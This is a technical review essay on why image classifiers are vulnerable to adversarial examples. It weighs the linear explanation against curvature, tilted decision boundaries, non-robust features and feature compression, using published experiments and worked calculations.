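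The numerical guarantee is loose. With L = 1, β = 0.1 and a 1% failure probability, limiting the gradient change to 10% over a distance of 1 would require about 92 million unused dimensions, assuming the network has as many hidden units as unused dimensions. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 dimensions in total. The small gradient changes that Melamed and colleagues measured in robust networks are therefore evidence separate from the theorem.

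The theorem's lower bound would also no longer hold under weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nothing in the data restores the off-subspace weights, so they would shrink steadily, and the off-subspace gradient would shrink with them. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies these weights by 0.99995. After 78,200 steps (200 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128), only 2% of their original size would remain.

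Photographs also contain noise and fine detail, so they are unlikely to lie exactly in a linear subspace with many fewer dimensions. If the data vary only a little in some direction, training changes the corresponding weights slowly instead of not at all. The theorem may still describe early training well in that case, but this isn't guaranteed.

#### Training that favours fragile networks

Other theorems show that training itself can lead to fragile networks, but they don't establish whether those networks are nearly linear. Montanari and Wu describe a result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) for two-layer ReLU networks trained on at most about √d examples, where d is the input dimension. If gradient flow converges to a network that classifies every training example correctly, that network is not robust. For CIFAR-10, the limit would be about 55 examples, far fewer than its 50,000 training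 images. According to Melamed and colleagues, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) also shows that gradient methods are biased towards non-robust networks.

These results are closer to practice in that the weights depend fully on the data. They prove that small perturbations can change a network's answer, but this can happen whether the output changes linearly or curves sharply along the perturbation.

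### Flat decision boundaries

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to any classifier with smooth boundaries between pairs of classes, whether its weights are random or trained. Its condition concerns the curvature of those boundaries. The curvature of a boundary is defined as 1/q, where q is the largest radius such that a ball of that radius can be placed against any point of the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. A flat boundary has a curvature of zero.

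Suppose the nearest point on the boundary is at distance r, and the attacker may use any perturbation in a random subspace of m dimensions. The theorem requires

q ≥ 5ζrd/m,

where ζ is a constant that depends on m and on the desired probability, and is close to 1 for large m. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary within the subspace is then about √(d/m) times r, as for a linear classifier.

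The condition involves d/m and not its square root because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the sideways distance travelled. To reach a flat boundary at distance r, a perturbation in the random subspace has to travel about r√(d/m), mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius q curves away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2q). With s = r√(d/m) and q = 5rd/m, the curvature moves the boundary by only about r/10.

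For a single random direction, m is 1 and the condition is strict. Some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, so a perturbation along them must be very large to cross it, which makes ζ large. For 3,072 input dimensions, the radius q would have to be about 17 million times r to guarantee the result with 80% probability.

#### Measurements in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on four trained networks: two small convolutional networks (LeNet), one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and two larger VGG networks for ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest perturbation in a random subspace with the smallest one overall. For subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, the rule predicts a ratio of 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11. Agreement was closer for larger subspaces.

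This is good evidence that the √(d/m) rule holds for standard trained networks, which the random-network theorems do not cover. It only partly tests the contrast between random noise and an attack, because even in the smallest subspaces the attacker could search about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues show only an example image for a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives a similar √d rule for linear classifiers with random weights under both kinds of noise, and reports that the resulting bounds accurately predict the robustness of deep image classifiers.

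The boundary's curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so instead of measuring it directly, Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The boundary was nearly flat in these slices, except at corners where a third class began. The curvature visible in one set of slices was low enough to satisfy the theorem's condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the full space's dimensions. But a slice can easily miss a few strongly curved directions, so the plots do not establish that the condition holds.

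#### A flat boundary with a curved output

A network's output can be nonlinear even when its decision boundary is perfectly flat. Let s be the distance from an image to a flat boundary, and compare two networks whose margins between the top two logits are s and s³. Both change their answer at s = 0, so they have the same boundary, and the √d rule holds for both. At s = 1, the linear approximation of the first network gives the correct distance to the boundary, 1. The second network has a margin of 1 and a slope of 3, so its linear approximation gives a distance of 1/3. The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues are therefore compatible with large errors in the linear approximation at the image.

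## What the measurements say about why adversarial examples exist

Standard networks are fragile mainly because their logits change steeply compared with the margin by which the correct class leads. An attacker can make many small changes to the input whose effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. The measurements support this part of the linear explanation, but they give less support to the claim that networks stay close to linear as far as the adversarial example. That claim is more accurate for robust networks than for standard ones, whose fragility it was meant to explain.

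Let m be the margin at an image, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and let g be the margin's input gradient. The linear explanation combines three premises:

| Premise | Standard networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment*: small changes along the gradient add up, and random ones cancel | Holds | Holds |
| *Near-linearity*: the network stays close to its linear approximation as far as the adversarial example | Holds for weak attacks, often fails at the usual budgets | Holds much better |
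| *Steepness*: ε‖g‖₁ is larger than m | Holds for many images | Fails for most images |

If the network is both nearly linear and steep enough, the perturbation −ε·sign(g) lowers the margin by about ε‖g‖₁ and changes the network's answer. Random noise of the same size usually does not change the answer because it is poorly aligned with g.

### Why random noise does so little

Alignment follows from how dot products work, so it holds for any gradient in a high-dimensional space, however the network was trained. If a network has ten logits and is linear near an image with 3,072 input values, at most ten independent directions affect the output. On average, only 0.3% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those directions. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that some directions have no effect at any distance. A linear layer that turns n numbers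 into a smaller number k ignores at least n − k independent directions, so a perturbation along them can be large enough to hide the picture from a person without changing the output.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations on convolutional networks that each distinguished between two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they took the length of the smallest successful perturbation they had found, then tried 2,000 random perturbations no longer than a fixed multiple of that length. With a limit of twice that length, at least one random perturbation fooled the network on 0.17% of the images, rising to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

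Random perturbations have to be much longer than adversarial ones to cause an error, but the gap is smaller than a flat decision boundary would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one typically moves an image only 18% of the way to a flat boundary. The chance that any of 2,000 such perturbations crosses it is about 0.003%. With a flat boundary, the random perturbations would have to be about 16 times as long as the adversarial one for half of the images to fail. Either the boundary bends towards the images at these distances, or the attack missed shorter adversarial perturbations and the true multiple was higher than ten.

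Sutton and colleagues call the contrast between noise and attack the *paradox of apparent stability*. They prove that if an image lies close to a locally linear boundary, the chance that random noise carries it across falls exponentially with the dimension. They also construct a case in which the contrast disappears, because the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows and random noise keeps a fixed chance of changing the answer. Their theory explains why testing with noise fails to reveal adversarial examples. It assumes that the distance to the boundary is short, so it is compatible with any explanation of why.

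#### Does a higher dimension make attacks stronger?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the argument from high dimension unconvincing. The attack's effect on a linear output w·x grows with the number of inputs, but so does w·x itself if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them stays constant.

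They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at two image sizes, 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many inputs did not make the classifier more fragile.

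The objection is correct for this classifier, whose weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7. Real digits align with these weights, so their pixels' contributions to w·x add up, as the attacker's do. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, w·x would typically grow only as √d, where d is the number of inputs, while the attack's effect would grow as d. With pixel values of about 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack would shift the output by 3.5 times its typical size at 3,072 inputs and by 7 times at 12,288. The convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged photographs behaved more like a classifier with unrelated signs, because their gradients grew roughly as √d.

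In both cases, the gap between the effects of random noise and an adversarial attack widens as the input dimension grows. Enlarging the digit images from 28 to 200 pixels per side doesn't change the strength of an attack of fixed size per pixel, relative to the output, but it makes independent noise on each pixel about seven times weaker because more of the random changes cancel.

### How much of the fragility is linear

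Chen and colleagues measured how much a CIFAR-10 network's outputs changed under Gaussian noise and under PGD. The table gives the root-mean-square change at multiples of a base size ε.

| Perturbation size | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.12 | 6.20 |
| 2ε | 0.32 | 6.32 |
| 4ε | 0.81 | 5.54 |
| 8ε | 1.79 | 5.61 |
| 16ε | 3.39 | 6.66 |
| 32ε | 5.00 | 11.27 |

At the smallest size, PGD moved the outputs about 51 times as far as noise did. A linear function of 3,072 inputs would give a similar factor, 44 to 55, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the outputs did not respond linearly to either perturbation. In a linear network, each doubling of the size would double the change in the outputs. The first two doublings of the noise multiplied the change by about 2.6, so the outputs responded nonlinearly even along random directions. Under PGD, a sixteenfold increase in the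 budget raised the change by only 7%. This increase may be small partly because the attack maximises the loss rather than the movement of the outputs, and may not use the whole of a large budget.

The gap between single-step and iterated attacks roughly limits how much of the fragility the linear explanation can cover. In the experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a standard ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of about 95% kept 38% accuracy under single-step FGSM at 4/255 and 0.2% under iterated PGD. FGSM therefore fooled the network on about 60% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If the network were steep and nearly linear around an image, a single step should usually succeed, so the linear explanation can cover at most roughly these 60%. The true share is probably lower, because curvature can also help a single step succeed. For the remaining 40%, the attack has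 to follow the gradient as it changes.

#### What Sotoudeh and Thakur falsified

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur claim to have falsified the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation. In their experiments, the line from an image to its adversarial example crossed more than one linear region, and the gradient varied too much along it to count as nearly constant.

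The linear explanation only requires the gradient at the image to predict the change in the margin at the end of the path, so neither condition is necessary. An error in that prediction weakens the explanation only if the margin falls less than predicted. If the margin falls further, the network is even more fragile than its gradient suggests. The experiments by Sotoudeh and Thakur don't rule out this weaker version, because they measured changes in the whole gradient rather than in the margin. The weaker version fails for images that fool the network under PGD but not FGSM.

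A more direct test would be to compute ε‖g‖₁ and m for every test image, list the images for which the gradient predicts a wrong answer, and count how many of them the network misclassifies after a single step. Cubuk and colleagues did something similar on MNIST and found that the predictions were most accurate for images already close to the decision boundary.

### Curvature as a cause of fragility

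Curvature could also be the cause of adversarial examples, and making networks more linear could reduce them. Penalizing curvature makes networks more robust, and standard networks are more curved than robust ones. The clearest case is catastrophic overfitting. The linear explanation does not apply to a network that has collapsed in this way, because a step along its gradient usually fails to produce an adversarial example, and the adversarial examples it does have depend on curvature.

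Curvature is not necessary for adversarial examples, since linear classifiers also have them. In standard networks, it probably shortens the distance to an adversarial example by a modest factor. If the remainder at the adversarial example is q times the first-order change and adds to it, a linear network with the same gradient would need a perturbation 1 + q times as long to change the output by the same amount. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured a remainder about as large as the first-order change, which gives a factor of two. By comparison, aligning the perturbation with the gradient makes an attack 44 to 55 times as effective as noise. The comparison is rough because they measured the loss rather than the output and used weak perturbations, so the factor may be larger at the full budget.

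#### Selection by the attack

Some of the curvature that researchers find along adversarial directions is there because the attack looked for it. Suppose an attacker can choose between three perturbations:

| Perturbation | First-order change | Remainder | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average remainder is zero, but the attacker chooses B, so measuring only the chosen perturbation gives a remainder of 0.5. With thousands of dimensions to search, an iterated attack has far more chances to find directions like B. A large remainder along a PGD perturbation therefore does not show that the network is unusually curved in most directions that raise the loss.

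FGSM uses only the gradient at the image, so it can't select for the remainder in this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion still found a much larger error along FGSM perturbations than along random ones of the same length. The curvature of the softmax can explain this, and so can the tendency of the loss gradient to point in a strongly curved direction.

Researchers add another kind of selection when they keep only successful attacks, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did in the experiment on linear pieces. If a negative remainder cancels the effect of an FGSM step, the attack fails and the image drops out of the sample. The way the network curves around the remaining images may therefore not be typical of how it curves in general.

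Researchers could reduce selection by the attack by computing a perturbation on one network and measuring the remainder on another, trained separately. Curvature peculiar to the first network would not carry over to the second.

### Steepness and the margin

Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier that is not vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used 100 by 100 pixel images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes, learned weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

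This classifier meets the alignment and near-linearity conditions. If each of the 5,000 weights on the right is 1, the margin from black to the grey boundary is 5,000 × 0.5, or 2,500. Changing every pixel by 8/255 in the aligned direction shifts the output by about 157, while changing each by the same amount with a random sign typically shifts it by 2.2. The attack therefore has about 71 times the effect of noise, but it covers only 6% of the margin, so the classifier does not meet the steepness condition.

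The example refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' general claim that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient for adversarial examples. Their argument still holds for classifiers that are steep relative to their margins, but it is incomplete without explaining why those classifiers are steep.

Steepness has to be measured relative to the margin, as an experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* illustrates. They treated smaller weights as a weaker form of linearity and trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay. Under FGSM, the networks' confidence clearly depended on the weight decay, but their accuracy curves crossed repeatedly. One would expect this if weight decay mainly rescales the logits, because rescaling changes the gradient and the margin by the same factor and leaves the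 network just as easy to fool.

#### Why robust networks can be more linear

Robust networks are more linear than standard ones within the perturbation budget, so linearity alone cannot be the cause of adversarial examples. Robust networks also have smaller gradients than standard ones, so for most images the aligned shift ε‖g‖₁ does not exceed the margin. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer linear pieces makes a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of pieces, or whether something else causes both.

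Goodfellow and colleagues used "too linear" partly to describe how a network behaves over the whole input space, not just near each image. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so they noted that it cannot be constant near its training images and still give different outputs for different images. A network with a hidden layer can do this if it is flat around each image and changes in between. Such a network is more linear locally but less linear overall, so a robust network that is more linear near its training images can still support their view that having the same steep slope everywhere is harmful. Their shallow RBF network, which responds only locally, misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST, with low confidence, but the deeper RBF networks they tried to train had high training error.

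Robust networks still have adversarial examples for some images. The linear explanation may fit these better than it fits the ones in standard networks, given how straight the logits were in most of the examples that Melamed and colleagues plotted.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin attribute steepness to the angle of the decision boundary. Photographs vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt towards a direction with little variation and still give most photographs the same label as before, but the tilt brings it closer to all of them.

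The reference for measuring tilt is the *nearest-centroid classifier*, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closest. Its weights point from one class average to the other, and tilting the boundary means turning the weights away from that line. Suppose the images are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 along the line and one millionth along some direction perpendicular to it. Turning the weights from 9° to 81° towards this second direction changes the answer for only 0.2% of the images, so the classifier is almost as accurate as before, and it is still exactly linear. But the distance to the boundary, which is proportional to the cosine of the angle, shrinks to about 16% of its former value, and so does the length of the perturbation an attacker needs.

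A classifier may tilt in this way to fit noise in the training data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which no classifier can label correctly except by chance. The weights of a regularised support vector machine, which tolerates some training errors, turned by only about 3°. Without regularisation, the machine fitted every training image and its weights turned by about 87°. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* shows the same effect with a single noisy training example, which an unregularised classifier fits by tilting strongly.

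On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so some of the tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting. Regularisation also depended on how the data were scaled. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images so that every direction had the same variance, which made tiny variations count as much as large ones. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but its adversarial perturbations were about 10⁻¹⁸ long. At that distance, random noise also fools the classifier, as in the case constructed by Sutton and colleagues.

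#### Do deep networks tilt?

Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting makes deep networks fragile by causing a non-linear form of tilting. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model* points out. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. This would explain why training with stronger attacks produces networks whose adversarial examples lie closer to the set of natural images.

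The theorems on data in a linear subspace show how the boundary can tilt without overfitting. The random weights left over at right angles to the subspace tilt it in directions where the training images do not vary. The support vector machines had no such leftover weights, and Tanay and Griffin found that their boundaries never tilted in these directions, where there is no noise to fit.

Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the networks could not have fitted the same noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the average of twelve separately trained maxout networks and caused an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network. They also report that dropout and other general methods for reducing overfitting do not make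 networks much less vulnerable. The failure of weight decay is weaker evidence against overfitting, because Tanay and Griffin showed that regularisation prevents tilting only when it acts directly on the pixels, and deep networks work with learned features.

### Fragile features in the data

A network can also be steep because it learns to respond to faint patterns that help it predict the class. Photographs contain many such patterns that people do not notice and that an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation. These are called *non-robust features*.

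Suppose that in an invented dataset of 3,072-pixel images, each pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than grey in one class and 0.02 darker in the other. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 hides this difference in any single pixel. Adding up all the pixels separates the classes with 99.99% accuracy, because the class averages lie at +61 and −61 and the sum has a standard deviation of only about 17. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, toward the other class shifts the sum by 96 and reverses the typical answer. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by 1.7.

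All three premises of the linear explanation hold here. The weights point exactly from one class average to the other, so the boundary is not tilted. No other classifier would do better, whatever the shape of its boundary, because an attacker can shift both classes to the same grey average and make them indistinguishable.

The non-robust features and linear explanations are therefore compatible. Non-robust features explain why the gradient points where it does, and linear behaviour explains how tiny changes along it add up. Both explanations, like boundary tilting, predict that noise has little effect, so comparing random and adversarial directions cannot distinguish among the three.

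Experiments on transfer and retraining are more informative. Networks trained on the same task should learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that a classifier trained only on another network's adversarial examples can still learn to distinguish the classes. This would be surprising if the perturbations just reflected noise the first network had overfitted.

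### Compressed features

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the gap between random and worst-case perturbations cannot explain why neural networks are fragile, because even an optimal classifier has such a gap. They instead compare a network's worst case with the optimal classifier's.

In the simplest example from Gao and colleagues, there are d classes, each consisting of a single point with d normally distributed coordinates. A classifier that chooses the nearest point tolerates any perturbation shorter than about √(2d)/2, which is 39 for d = 3,072. They prove that if a network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others at every point, some perturbation whose length does not grow with d will make it fail. The perturbation they construct typically has a length of about 2. They report that the best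 classifier tolerates random perturbations of order d and adversarial ones of order √d, while the network tolerates random perturbations of order √d and adversarial ones of constant length. The ratio of random to adversarial tolerance is of order √d for both, so alignment alone does not explain why the network is less robust.

They attribute the difference to the gradient's angle. Suppose the gradient g of the margin is constant, the nearest image of another class is at distance L, and the margin changes by D on the way there. If θ is the angle between that path and the gradient, then

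D = ‖g‖L cos θ.

An attacker who follows the gradient instead needs a perturbation of length D/‖g‖, which equals L cos θ. If cos θ is 0.1, the perturbation is one tenth as long as the path to the other image. Gao and colleagues call this *feature compression*, because the network responds to only a small part of the difference between the images.

By the formula, a smaller cosine requires a longer gradient for a given D and L. Feature compression may therefore be one reason the gradient is steep, much like boundary tilting, which also turns the gradient away from the difference between the classes. Gao and colleagues, however, present the angle as an alternative to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' emphasis on the gradient's size. For networks whose gradient is not constant, Gao and colleagues assume only that its length is similar on both paths.

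In experiments on small ReLU networks with 12 inputs, the network tolerated a perturbation about 0.33 times as long as the best classifier did, according to a local estimate. Two unrelated directions in 12 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.29, so the gradients were hardly better aligned with the difference between the classes than random directions would be.

The feature compression and non-robust features explanations have conflicting implications for whether the fragility is avoidable. In the simplest example, each class is a single point, so the nearest-point classifier is perfectly accurate and as robust as possible. In the invented dataset of faint pixel differences, the most accurate classifier also responds to only a small part of the difference between two images (cos θ is about 0.09), but no classifier can be robust there. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which networks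 trained only on robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks, which suggests that non-robust features are not the whole cause.

Photographs probably lie between these extremes. The best robust network on CIFAR-10 keeps 75.3% accuracy under adversarial perturbations of 8/255, so much of the fragility of standard networks is avoidable. But robust training also tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images, which would make sense if some of the features the network gave up were useful.
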